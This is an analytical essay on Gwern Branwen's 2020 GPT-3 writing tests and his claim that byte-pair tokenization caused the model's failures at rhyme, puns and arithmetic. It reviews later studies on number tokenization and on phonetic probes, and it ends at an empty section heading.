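# Gwern Branwen's GPT-3 writing tests and the claim that tokenization caused its failures

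## Gwern's 2020 tests of GPT-3 and his explanation of its failures

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, announced it in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), 116 times as many as OpenAI's 2019 model, GPT-2. In June 2020 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and researcher who publishes essays on his own website, got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on poems, parodies, puns, dialogue, logic and arithmetic. He published the results on two long web pages, "GPT-3 Creative Fiction" and "GPT-3 Nonfiction".

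Gwern thought GPT-3 was astonishing, but it was much worse than he expected at rhymes, puns, anagrams and arithmetic. He blamed this on how OpenAI prepared the text. GPT-3 receives text as tokens rather than letters. These are chunks of text, often whole words, determined by a method called byte-pair encoding (BPE). He argued that a model that never receives the letters will struggle with any task that depends on them.

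That diagnosis contains three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The weakest claim is that the encoding does some harm. A stronger one is that it was the main cause of the failures Gwern saw, and the strongest is that only a different encoding would fix them.

### How he tested

Gwern used the largest version of GPT-3 through the Playground, a web page where OpenAI let selected users try the model. It was a base model, trained only to predict text, and he steered it entirely with prompts, the text that the model continues. With GPT-2, he had needed fine-tuning (further training on a chosen body of texts) to get decent poetry. OpenAI did not yet offer fine-tuning for GPT-3, and he came to doubt that he needed it.

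Good prompts took work, though. When he wanted literary parodies, GPT-3 would start one and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. He solved this by writing the first two or three sentences of an example parody himself. The model then produced dozens of pairs of works and parodies.

GPT-3's output also depended on the sampling settings. For each position in a text, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program then picks one. The temperature setting controls how often the program picks an unlikely token. Gwern set it high for fiction, up to 1, and recommended a low setting for questions with one right answer. He also tried best-of sampling, which generates several completions and keeps the one with the highest probability under the model. This seemed to help with tricky questions, but it made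 repetition and recitation more likely in poetry, because the most probable continuation of a famous poem is its original text. With every setting he tried, GPT-3 responded to his requests for a new "Jabberwocky" with chunks of Lewis Carroll's original.

Gwern liked the parodies best. They included Harry Potter rewritten in the styles of other authors and many variations on the "Navy Seal copypasta", a boastful rant that internet users have copied and mocked for years. His showpiece was a recreation of the Electronic Bard, the machine in Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad* that writes verse to order. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, called his work the "most comprehensive survey" of what GPT-3 could do. Literary Hub also covered it, in *From Hemingway-inspired fan fiction to pun-filled poems*. The headline mentions puns, which were among the things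 Gwern had found GPT-3 worst at.

Gwern measured progress by how many poems he had to read to find one worth showing off. With the full-size GPT-2 it took 50 to 100, and with GPT-3 it took about five, perhaps as few as three. The gain is large even though the figures are rough. He started counting only once he had the prompt right, so the figures leave out the samples he discarded while fixing it. They also depend on the reader's standards as well as the model. In the blog post *GPT 2 Poetry* (2020), another hobbyist fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 less than a quarter the size of the one Gwern had used, and found 5 to 10% of its snippets decent, or one in 10 to 20. This doesn't contradict Gwern's result, because a snippet is easier to get right than a poem and "decent" is a lower bar than "worth showing off".

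When a reader asked for unselected output, Gwern pointed to random samples that OpenAI had released, and explained that the Playground failed too often for him to generate a hundred completions of one prompt. His pages therefore contain many examples but rarely report how often GPT-3 succeeded or failed. Arram Sabeti (2020) describes a more controlled test from the same summer in *GPT-3*. He kept the title and made-up author of a short story fixed, changed only the line above them, and ran each of four versions five times. As he had expected, "Here is an award winning short story" gave better prose than "I wrote this short story plz enjoy". However, the test produced only twenty stories, and he judged them himself.

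The nonfiction page tests GPT-3 on a wider range of tasks, including answering common-sense questions, solving anagrams, cleaning up text extracted from PDFs, drawing ASCII art, and stating how confident it is in an answer.

Gwern kept editing the fiction page for years, and most of its passages are undated. The page was online by 15 July 2020, when *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a post on the community site MetaFilter, linked to it. It included the tokenization diagnosis by 24 July, when a reader summarized it publicly. But the paragraphs explaining the diagnosis now mention GPT-4, which was released in 2023, so at least some of their current wording was written after the tests.

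### Byte-pair encoding

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. The simplest kind makes every character a token. The tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) begins with a tokenizer of this kind that has a vocabulary of 65 characters. The model has a table with one row of adjustable numbers for each character, and the character's index number determines which row goes into the network. GPT-3 has the same kind of table with 50,257 rows, most of which stand for chunks of several letters.

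Byte-pair encoding chooses the chunks by starting with single symbols, counting every adjacent pair in a body of text, merging the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeating the count and merge until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. For example, the text might consist of 18 words: "night" six times, "kite" five times, "right" four times and "bite" three times. When two pairs are equally frequent in this example, the algorithm merges the one that comes first in the word.

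| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i + g | 10 | ig |
| 2 | ig + h | 10 | igh |
| 3 | igh + t | 10 | ight |
| 4 | i + t | 8 | it |
| 5 | it + e | 8 | ite |
| 6 | n + ight | 6 | night |
| 7 | k + ite | 5 | kite |
| 8 | r + ight | 4 | right |

After five merges, "night" is n + ight and "right" is r + ight, so a model could learn that they rhyme from the token they share. "Night" and "kite" also rhyme, but they already have no token in common. After eight merges, "night", "right" and "kite" are single tokens with unrelated index numbers, so the input no longer shows even the spelling that "night" and "right" share. The benefit is that the text is now 21 tokens long instead of 82 letters.

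The real tokenizer does this with bytes, the units in which computers store text. According to Sebastian Raschka's tutorial *BPE from scratch*, a byte has 256 possible values, and these normally supply the first 256 tokens, so the tokenizer can encode any text, including words that were not in its training text. GPT-2's vocabulary adds 50,000 merges and an end-of-text marker, and GPT-3 uses the same scheme.

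OpenAI had a good reason to use byte-pair encoding. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at once, including both the prompt and the answer. Gwern estimated that the encoding shrinks a text to as little as a third of its length in characters, so about three times as much text fits within that limit.

Before Gwern's tests, the blogger Nostalgebraist had described problems with GPT-2's tokenizer in a post called *bpe blues*, which Gwern had in mind when he tested GPT-3. The tokenizer attaches a space to the word that follows it and treats capitals as different symbols, so the same word can be encoded as several unrelated sets of tokens. For example, "farther" is one token in the middle of a sentence but three at the start: a capital F with its space, "art", and "her". Nostalgebraist compared the result to several separate copies of English, each of which the model has to learn.

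A follow-up about GPT-3, *bpe blues +*, states the principle that Gwern's argument depends on: any pattern that the chunking hides "must be memorized as arbitrary facts". The post also describes how erratically the tokenizer splits numbers. Nostalgebraist ended unsure whether the problem mattered, because it had looked just as crippling for ordinary words, which GPT had handled famously well.

This is a fair objection, and I think the best answer to it concerns what the training text contains.

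"Hello" and "hello" appear in nearly the same contexts millions of times, so a model that learns from context will soon treat them alike. "Night" and "kite" usually appear in different contexts, and apart from verse and the occasional pronunciation guide, very little in ordinary text shows that they sound similar.

### From hidden letters to bad rhymes

With GPT-2, Gwern could not tell whether the bad rhymes came from the encoding or from a model that was "rather stupid in many ways". GPT-3's wrong-sounding word choices stood out more because it could also define a pun, discuss rhyme and write sharp satire. The prompt for "The Universe Is a Glitch", one of the poems he was proudest of, described "remarkable use of metaphor, rhyme, and meter". The poem opens by pairing "requires" with "desire", but the next several lines don't rhyme.

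Gwern attributes GPT-3's trouble with rhyme to its tokenizer, which replaces words with index numbers before training starts. These numbers don't show how a word is spelled or pronounced, so two rhyming words look no more alike to the model than two that don't rhyme. The model has to learn rhymes from which tokens tend to appear together in rhyming positions, and it has to do this for "every pairwise possibility". Twenty words that all rhyme form 190 pairs, and the separate tokens for versions of each word with capitals and spaces multiply that number. Poets rarely or never use most of these pairs, so, he argues, the model memorizes the common rhymes, fails on the rest, and improves only slowly as it grows.

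The step about pairs is the weakest, because a model doesn't have to store rhymes pair by pair. Each token has its own row of numbers, and training could in principle encode something about the word's sound in that row, so that 20 facts would replace 190. Gwern noticed that GPT-3 could write more English words in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which spells words by their sounds, than he would have guessed. That is knowledge about single words, and it is in some tension with his statement that the encoding erases phonetics from the training data.

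His confidence varies between passages. In some, he calls the encoding a "plausible explanation" or a "suspicion" and says GPT-3 "rhymes reasonably well". In others, he writes without qualification that GPT-3 cannot rhyme. Without dates for these passages, it is unclear whether he became more certain over time or was just being emphatic.

If he is right, reformatting a text so that its letters or digits become separate, consistent tokens should help, and he reported that it did for anagrams, acrostics and, with commas in the numbers, arithmetic. No prompt, however clever, should make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and a larger model should rhyme only slightly better. Developers would also have reason to drop byte-pair encoding, which in his view was no longer useful now that they had enough computing power to do without it.

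Gwern can reconcile his two predictions about prompts, which seem to conflict. A prompt can supply the letters needed to solve an anagram, but it comes too late to supply the knowledge of how words sound that rhyming requires, which the model should have picked up in training. This explanation is coherent, but it lets the theory survive whether reformatting works or fails, so experiments with prompts can't do much to refute it for rhyme. His prediction about model size is easier to refute, because a bigger model that still used byte-pair encoding and rhymed fluently on unfamiliar words would count heavily against his theory.

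It is not known when he wrote down the predictions, which matters for how much credit they deserve. In the current version of the passage, he next says that many users had already tried to make GPT-3 rhyme, partly to prove him wrong, and had "failed miserably". He must have added at least that sentence after the first version of the page.

### Four usual causes, and a failure that fits none of them

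Gwern saw tokenization as one of several causes of GPT-3's failures. His rule of thumb, also undated, was that GPT-3's errors usually come from a context window that is too short, a bad prompt, byte-pair encoding, or random sampling that happens to pick a wrong answer over a right one. He considered explanations such as "language models will never solve X" only after ruling these out.

His parity test shows why it is worth ruling out tokenization as the cause of a failure. The task is to read a string of 0s and 1s and output 1 if the number of 1s is odd, and 0 if it is even. So 101 gives 0 and 1101 gives 1. Byte-pair encoding could interfere with this task by grouping digits together, but an answer in an undated LessWrong thread, *How well can the GPT architecture solve the parity task*, describes a version that prevents this by putting a space between adjacent digits. GPT-3 still failed,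 mostly by copying the previous line. It gave 0 and 1 about even probabilities, and Gwern reports on the fiction page that these stayed about even however many worked examples he added.

The more likely cause of GPT-3's failure at parity is the amount of computation the task takes. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so part of the string gives a model no information about it. GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, and Gwern thought that some problems require more sequential steps than this allows. His remedy was to have the model write out the steps. Other users tried this on parity with some success. One invented a notation for working through the digits a pair at a time, which GPT-3 followed with a few mistakes.

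A tester who stopped after the unspaced digits could easily have blamed the tokenizer for a failure it didn't cause. Stopping after the spaced digits could have led to the conclusion that GPT-3 had no way of working out parity, which would also have been too strong.

### What a failed prompt proves

Gwern's slogan against the second mistake was "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". GPT-3 may give a wrong answer because the prompt is poor, the examples are too few or the settings are wrong. He wrote that the question is whether any prompt works.

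The rule came up constantly in arguments over the work of Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models. Marcus had published common-sense questions that GPT-2 got wrong. Gwern gave GPT-3 the same questions, and it did well. A user repeated the test in the 2020 LessWrong thread *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* and got the same result.

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then wrote new questions. Their article for MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), argued that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". In one of their examples, the narrator has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's, has yet to pick them up, and asks where they are. GPT-3 continued, "I have a lot of clothes." OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He tried almost every prompt twice, once at temperature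 0, where the model returns the most probable text, and once at a setting that allowed more variation (Marcus and Davis, 2020, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*). *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) later reported 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in the 157 runs.

Gwern objected to how the critics had chosen their questions. He said they first tried the questions on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a fine-tuned GPT-3, and kept the ones it failed. If so, the 70 failures can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 fails at common sense, because the critics had looked for failures. This is a good objection, and it also applies to Gwern's own pages, since he had looked for successes.

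The rule also has a weakness when the model succeeds. One early user asked AI Dungeon how many cookies there are on four plates with two cookies each, and needed 20 attempts to get "eight". A program that picked whole numbers from 1 to 20 at random would hit eight at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, so that success proves nothing. Another user posed the same question as a numbered textbook exercise and got a correct answer with a reason attached, which is much better evidence and supports Gwern's advice about prompts. In the same LessWrong thread, someone got an apt reply to a made-up logic puzzle on the first attempt and "a bunch of nonsense" on several more. They concluded that GPT-3 was perfectly capable of sophisticated logic but thought it was supposed to act dumb, an explanation that could excuse any failure.

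Gwern's claim that no prompt will make GPT-3 rhyme fluently conflicts with his own rule, because failed prompts cannot prove that an ability is absent, however many people try them. He applied a double standard to some extent, since he told critics to try harder when GPT-3 failed at common sense but accepted its failure at rhyme as real.

Gwern's explanation for GPT-3's failure to rhyme is reasonable, but his tests do not establish it, and his page states it too categorically. He could point to tokenization as a mechanism that would produce the failure, and it also accounted for trouble with anagrams and acrostics, where changing the format helped. Reading the model's probabilities directly, as in the parity test, also removes the randomness of sampling, although it does not rule out that a better prompt would have worked.

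The rule is a much weaker objection to claims that an encoding hurts performance. Researchers can test such a claim by giving the model the same problems many times in two formats and counting the right answers, without having to prove that the model lacks an ability. Rhyme was hard to test this way because no simple respelling restores a word's sound to the prompt in a form GPT-3 could reliably use. Arithmetic was easy to test because adding commas to the numbers changes how the tokenizer splits them without changing the problem.

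## Arithmetic: how splitting numbers into tokens affects the answer

OpenAI had already tested GPT-3's arithmetic when it announced the model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest version got every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. Its accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and 9% with five. When it got an answer wrong, it had often failed to carry a 1.

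The drop roughly matches the way GPT-3's tokenizer treats numbers. In the follow-up to *bpe blues*, Nostalgebraist checked every number up to 9999 and found that all one- and two-digit numbers are single tokens, but only 45% of three-digit numbers and 2% of four-digit numbers are. The tokenizer splits the rest by no obvious rule. For example, it splits 485 into 48 and 5, but 495 into 4 and 95. It keeps 2500 as a single token, but splits 3500 into 35 and 00, and 4500 into 4 and 500.

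This match doesn't prove much, because longer sums also have more digits to keep track of and more chances to miss a carry. Model size also mattered. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters got less than 20% of two-digit additions right, even though every two-digit number was a single token for them too. A larger model with the same tokenizer fixed that.

### Adding commas

Gwern took his main example from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, in which a questioner asks an imaginary machine to add 34957 to 70764. Turing's machine answers 105621, which is off by 100. GPT-3 answered 71492. When the numbers had commas and dollar signs, it gave the correct answer, $105,721.

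However, Gwern had also lowered the temperature to 0.15 and taken the best of 20 completions, so this example can't show that the commas made the difference. The model's probabilities, which he also looked at, are more informative. GPT-3 gave low probabilities to all its answers when the numbers had no commas, and those answers were always wrong. With commas, it gave much higher probabilities to both the numbers and the answers.

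A second example came from Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, who had used it to illustrate GPT-3's limits. GPT-3 could solve x + 4 = 10, but for x + 40000 = 100000 it answered 50000. Gwern added commas and got 60,000, again using a low temperature and the best of 20. He reports that the version without commas still failed, which makes this closer to a fair comparison, though it covers only one equation.

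Matt Brockman, another early user, tested thousands of sums with numbers of widely different sizes. By Gwern's account, commas made GPT-3 about three times as accurate, and dollar signs helped a little more. So the format of the numbers mattered, and Gwern's own examples were not flukes. The reason is less clear, because commas change more than the tokens.

Commas also make a sum look more like financial writing. Gwern suggested that GPT-3 may have learned arithmetic mostly from such writing, where many of the numbers on a page are sums or multiples of each other. The extra gain from dollar signs fits this idea better than it fits the tokenization theory, since a dollar sign makes a sum look like accounts but doesn't line up its digits.

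Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, report a result that fits Gwern's claim less well. They tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, on 100 pairs of numbers at each length, with three worked examples in the prompt. Codex could add the numbers in their ordinary form but failed almost completely with a separator between every two digits, even though the separators should have made the tokens consistent. Consistent tokens are evidently not enough if numbers written that way were rare in the model's training data.

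Brockman suspected left-to-right generation more than the tokens. People add from the right because carries move to the left, but GPT-3 has to write its answer from the left. In Turing's sum, the answer starts with 105 rather than 104 because 957 + 764 carries a 1, so GPT-3 needs that carry before it writes those first digits. This problem would remain with any tokenizer, unless the model wrote its answer backwards or did some working first.

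### How the groups line up

After GPT-3, many developers stopped using ordinary byte-pair encoding for numbers, though others kept it. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes the two main alternatives, a token for each digit and a token for every number of up to three digits.

| How the tokenizer splits numbers | Models | Tokens for 34957 |
|---|---|---|
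| Ordinary byte-pair encoding | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, OLMo | No fixed pattern |
| Groups of up to three digits, from the left | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 | 349 and 57 |
| Single digits | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen | 3, 4, 9, 5 and 7 |

Cutting from the left is regular, but the first token of the answer can have a different place value from the first tokens of the numbers being added. In Turing's sum, 349|57 + 707|64 = 105|721, the token 349 stands for 349 hundreds, while the token 105 stands for 105 thousands. To get the 105, a model has to add 349 and 707, add the 1 carried from 57 + 64, and drop the last digit of the result, 1,057. It then has to put that 7 at the start of the next token, before the 21.

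When numbers are written with commas, the tokenizer starts a new token at each comma, so the sum becomes 34|957 + 70|764 = 105|721. The right-hand groups add up to 1,721, which gives 721 and a carried 1, and the left-hand groups plus the carry add up to 105. Each token of the answer now depends only on the two tokens in the same position and a possible carry.

This explanation applies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3's tokenizer split numbers too irregularly for the chunks to be misaligned in any consistent way, and commas would have helped it mainly by keeping the chunks short. Even with commas, some splits were still irregular, because the tokenizer has no single token for some three-digit strings.

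### A controlled test

*Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested the effect of token alignment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test used 90 random addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, so that each number took up three tokens, and the temperature was set to 0. Each prompt included up to eight solved examples in the same format as the question. The two conditions differed only in whether the numbers had commas.

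With one example, GPT-3.5 got 68.5% right without commas and 95.6% with them. Eight examples raised these scores to 75.6% and 97.8%, which narrowed the gap only slightly. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, also given eight examples, got 84.4% right without commas and 98.9% with them.

To test whether commas helped GPT-3.5 only because numbers are often written with them, Singh and Strouse replaced them with spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs. Writing 8,302,080 as 8#302#080 worked about as well, though hardly anyone writes numbers that way. So the comma itself doesn't explain the result, but familiarity isn't quite ruled out, because GPT-3.5's training data must have included many numbers grouped in threes from the right, whatever the separator.

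The errors are better evidence against the familiarity explanation. Singh and Strouse wrote another 1,300 problems, 100 for each possible combination of lengths. When the answer was as long as the longer of the two numbers, GPT-3.5 got about 94% right even without commas. When a final carry made the answer one digit longer than either number, as in Turing's sum, its accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. If unfamiliar formatting were the cause, accuracy should have dropped on both kinds of problem.

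In almost all of these failures, GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit is the first in the answer's second token, like the 7 in 105|721, so it is the digit that has to move from one group to the next. The wrong digits showed little pattern beyond a slight tendency to be off by one.

However, GPT-3.5 could evidently handle some misalignment. In six of the nine combinations where it did well, the two numbers had different lengths, so their tokens didn't line up with each other. It did poorly when the answer's tokens lined up with neither number.

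GPT-3's 71492 doesn't look like this kind of error, since even its first three digits are wrong. That is another reason not to assume the GPT-3.5 result explains Gwern's example.

Commas also add tokens, which gives the model more computation. To control for this, Singh and Strouse padded the problems without commas with extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, which brought the prompt to 240 tokens, against 247 with commas. This did not close the gap. They also tried separators that kept the digits grouped from the left, which often lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of these odd-looking numbers, so that control is less clean than the one with spaces.

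Left-to-right generation, which Brockman suspected, can't explain the gap either, because GPT-3.5 wrote its answers from left to right in both conditions. The number of carries in a problem also made no clear difference to its accuracy. But writing from left to right could still lower accuracy in both conditions. Singh and Strouse cite two 2023 studies in which models added more accurately when they wrote the answer in reverse.

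Later versions of GPT-3.5 showed as large a gap as the first. The gap was smaller in GPT-4, shrank further in the June 2023 version, and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse think that larger models can partly overcome the effect of the tokenizer, and that the gap grew in Turbo because it is a smaller model than GPT-4. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, and the versions may differ in other ways.

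### Training with different number tokens

A finished model may do badly with one number format because of other aspects of its training. Singh and Strouse said the best test would be to train the same model on the same data several times, changing only how numbers are split into tokens. They considered this too expensive for academics with a large model, but researchers have done it with small ones.

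In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models with single-digit tokens consistently beat those with tokens of up to three digits, but needed longer inputs. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers a reason. Given 347 + 231, a model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one step, while a model with single-digit tokens can produce the 5 first and the other digits in later steps.

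*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) tests this idea more directly. Small models with the same design, training data and list of possible tokens learned to add three-digit numbers, each written as either one token or three. All numbers were written backwards, with 347 as 743, so no digit of the answer depended on a carry from a later one. This removed the difficulty Brockman had pointed to, but the choice of tokens still affected how well the models learned. Varying the tokens of the question and the answer separately showed that most of the effect came from the answer's tokens.

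Longer tokens can also stop a model from learning useful properties of numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared two models on six-digit addition, one with three-digit tokens and the other with a single token for most whole numbers. It tested them with probes, which are simple classifiers that look for information in a model's internal values. The probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 (the last of which is just the last digit) from the first model but not from the second.

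One result in the same paper complicates Nostalgebraist's worry about hidden patterns. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a probe could read the last digit of single-token numbers almost perfectly from their rows in the token table. The model had learned at least the last digit during training, even though the tokenizer hid the digits. Knowing a token's digits is evidently only part of what a model needs for addition.

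Splitting numbers into single digits does not fully solve the problem. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained a model on addition with numbers written in several forms. The model failed to learn five-digit addition when numbers were split into multi-digit chunks and struggled when they were split into single digits, but it learned easily when a marker next to each digit gave its place value. Even then, it did not learn a rule that worked for numbers of any length, regardless of its size or how much it was trained.

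### Working around the tokenizer

Writing out the steps helped GPT-3 with simple maths problems, as it had with parity, without any change to the tokenizer. One version of the prompt turned the problem into a dialogue with Holo, an anime character.

Akyürek and Akyürek tried a more conventional version, with examples that spelled out which digit to write and which to carry for each column, starting from the right. Codex could then do much of the addition with separated digits that it had failed at before. It was still no more accurate than when it answered sums in the ordinary format directly, and the written steps did not help in that format. Accuracy fell when the examples left out the carries, and simply telling the model to think step by step did not work.

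Singh and Strouse found that a much shorter remedy was enough for GPT-3.5. When it copied the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when they supplied the commas themselves. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* examined what small models learn during training and found that they depended mainly on the answer's tokens. That is compatible with the GPT-3.5 result, which concerns what a finished model can do with a prompt.

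The copying result is strong evidence against the claim that only a new encoding could fix arithmetic. GPT-3.5 could already regroup the digits, but it failed because it didn't do so unless prompted to write them out.

A calculator built into the model can also do the arithmetic. In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) added one to Llama 3.1 without changing the model's original parameters. The combined system got 98 to 99% right on a standard test with numbers of up to five digits, including multiplication. The tokenizer still affected the design, because Llama 3.1 splits numbers from the left and the calculator had serious problems until Dietz and Klakow aligned its digits from the left as well.

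Current models still use both main kinds of number token. OpenAI's open-weight models of 2025 have tokens for up to three digits, while the Chinese Qwen models use single digits. If a model answers a long sum directly, the tokenizer determines how many digits it must get right in each step. If it writes out its working, it can regroup the digits first and keep track of the carries. Many current systems can also run a short program that adds numbers of any practical length exactly, so the model only has to copy the digits correctly.

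## Rhyme and puns: whether a model can learn sounds from tokens

Commas can regroup the digits of a number, but punctuation can't show how a word sounds. English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation even for a reader who sees every letter. For example, "dough" and "cough" end in the same four letters but don't rhyme. A model trained only on text has to infer pronunciation indirectly, and Gwern thought byte-pair encoding made this so difficult that GPT-3 mostly memorized rhymes instead.

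### Attempts to make GPT-3 rhyme and pun

In a dialogue with Gwern about cat puns, GPT-3 could talk about puns but was bad at making them. It also incorrectly explained a joke about "Brick and Morty", a blend of "brick and mortar" and the cartoon series *Rick and Morty*. GPT-4, which still used byte-pair encoding, later explained the joke correctly. But one joke is weak evidence, and a reader can partly work this one out from the spelling, because "Brick" contains "Rick" and "Morty" starts like "mortar".

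Attempts to get GPT-3 to rhyme by writing words in IPA or spacing out their letters failed. This fits Gwern's view that a prompt comes too late to teach a model how words sound, but it also fits other explanations.

A LessWrong user called oceaninthemiddleofanisland suggested that GPT-3 struggles with rhyme because it adds one token at a time and can't go back to revise, whereas poets usually write several drafts. If GPT-3 happens to end a line with "orange", it can't replace the word with one that is easier to rhyme. On this view, rhyme, equations and computer code are all hard because each choice restricts the later ones and there is little room for error.

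The user then tested rhyme in AI Dungeon. Given a prompt full of groups of rhyming words, GPT-3 added words that rhymed about 40 to 60% of the time. The rest only looked as if they rhymed, like "dough" and "cough". Several remedies failed, including making multiple attempts, splitting words into syllables, repeating the word to be rhymed, and having GPT-3 write in IPA first. Supplying the rhyming words worked for only a handful of lines.

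The false rhymes suggest that GPT-3 had learned something about how words are spelled despite its tokenizer, but not how they sound. Giving it text letter by letter would not have been enough to prevent those mistakes.

Two results favour the planning objection. When the user supplied the rhymes, GPT-3 no longer needed to know which words rhyme, but it still couldn't consistently write lines that led to them. It also rhymed poorly in Russian. The user said the tokenizer splits Russian into single letters, and Russian is spelled mostly as it sounds, so this test nearly removes the effect of tokenization. However, GPT-3 had seen far less Russian than English, and the user gave no counts.

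### Why ChatGPT could rhyme

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was much harder to reconcile with Gwern's diagnosis. It still used byte-pair encoding, but it could write long stretches of flawless couplets and quatrains, and the rhymes weren't all clichés. Gwern was extremely surprised. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, denied that the company had added rhyming dictionaries or IPA text, or changed the tokenizer.

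After experimenting with ChatGPT, Gwern concluded that it had not learned a general ability to rhyme. His explanation was partly that the base model had memorized more rhyming pairs than he had assumed. OpenAI then trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with that model.

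Gwern supposed that some of these comparisons involved poems, and that the raters preferred rhyming verse because it is easier to judge. The reward model also takes tokens as input, so in his account it could recognize only rhymes that the base model had already memorized. Training would therefore make ChatGPT rhyme all the time and use only rhymes it had memorized. This is a case of mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing one kind of output.

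Gwern's hypothesis would also explain why ChatGPT seemed so fluent, because a model that chooses its own line endings can avoid every word it has no rhyme for. If Gwern is right, ChatGPT should do much worse when someone else picks the words, especially rare or invented ones, and it should have trouble writing verse that doesn't rhyme.

There is good evidence that GPT models have trouble writing unrhymed verse. Gwern cites Sawicki and colleagues (2023), who asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, known for his free verse. Even when the prompt contained 17 example poems, only about a quarter of the results departed from regular, rhymed stanzas. Telling the models not to rhyme usually didn't work either.

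But this is much stronger evidence for mode collapse than for the tokenization theory. If raters reward rhyme, a model that reads individual letters could become just as reluctant to stop rhyming. Gwern's later essay *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* allows for this, attributing the behaviour to "an interaction of BPEs with RLHF and/or rater biases". He also thought early versions of Anthropic's Claude wrote more varied poetry, and suggested this was because Anthropic relied on feedback from an AI that followed written principles and had no reason to favour rhyme.

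Gwern extended the tokenization argument to jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) found that over 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were the same 25. Gwern argued that a model that can't tell good puns from bad ones is safest repeating jokes it has memorized. He also pointed out that RLHF scores each answer separately, so the model isn't penalized for telling everyone the same joke. That could explain the repetition even if tokenization played no part.

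The evidence about unfamiliar words is weaker. Gwern asked ChatGPT to explain a simple pun he had made up and got six different explanations, all wrong. Another user asked it to rhyme some unusual words and reported that it got many right, with a few weird mistakes. Gwern replied that ChatGPT could still pick its answers from memorized rhymes, and that a proper test would ask whether two given words rhyme, or use words nobody had written before.

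This is a reasonable objection, but it makes the theory hard to refute with real words, since ChatGPT could always have memorized more pairs than expected. Invented words avoid that problem, but the tokenizer will usually split them into short pieces, which hide less of their spelling.

Another commenter had a simpler explanation. The base model might already have been finding rhymes but making them only slightly more likely, because most text can continue in many other ways. Training on feedback would then have taught the model to rely on them. If so, GPT-3 had learned more about rhyme by 2020 than its samples showed, as Gwern warned could happen in his slogan about sampling. He thought these explanations would be hard to distinguish from the outside, and suggested that researchers compare how much different models plan their rhymes internally.

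### Sounds in the token table

McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, later looked for information about sound in a smaller model, a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. They trained a probe to predict which of 44 phonemes, or distinct units of sound, a word contains from the word's row in the token table. The probe was correct for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they used a table of random numbers. Random numbers contain no information about sound, so the 42% presumably comes from guessing common phonemes and fitting chance patterns.

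This undermines Gwern's claim that a model has to learn rhymes pair by pair, since training can evidently put information about a word's sound into its row.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, McLaughlin and Khurana's team changed the rows. In one example, they took the row for "leet", subtracted the pattern the probe associated with its "ee" sound, and added the pattern for the vowel in "let". As they made the change larger, the model's rhymes tended to switch to words with the new vowel. A model that had only memorized a list of pairs would be unlikely to respond this way.

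The probe predicts which phonemes a word contains but not their order, so "cat" and "tack" have the same correct answer. English vowel sounds also correlate with their spelling, so the probe may be partly detecting letters.

One part of the network affected rhyming more than any other, and it seems to carry sound information from the prompt to the answer. The model still rhymed as before as long as this part or either of two similar ones was working. When the researchers disabled all three, the model stopped giving rhymes as single tokens and seemed to fall back on spelling. It assembled words from pieces, such as "l" and "ush" to rhyme with "plush", and only some of them rhymed.

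There is also evidence that a model can plan ahead while writing one token at a time. As McLaughlin and colleagues note, Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and found evidence that it plans rhymes. Gwern had guessed that ChatGPT did the same. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much later model than GPT-3, and Anthropic trained it as a chatbot, so GPT-3 may still have been bad at planning.

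### Separating the letters

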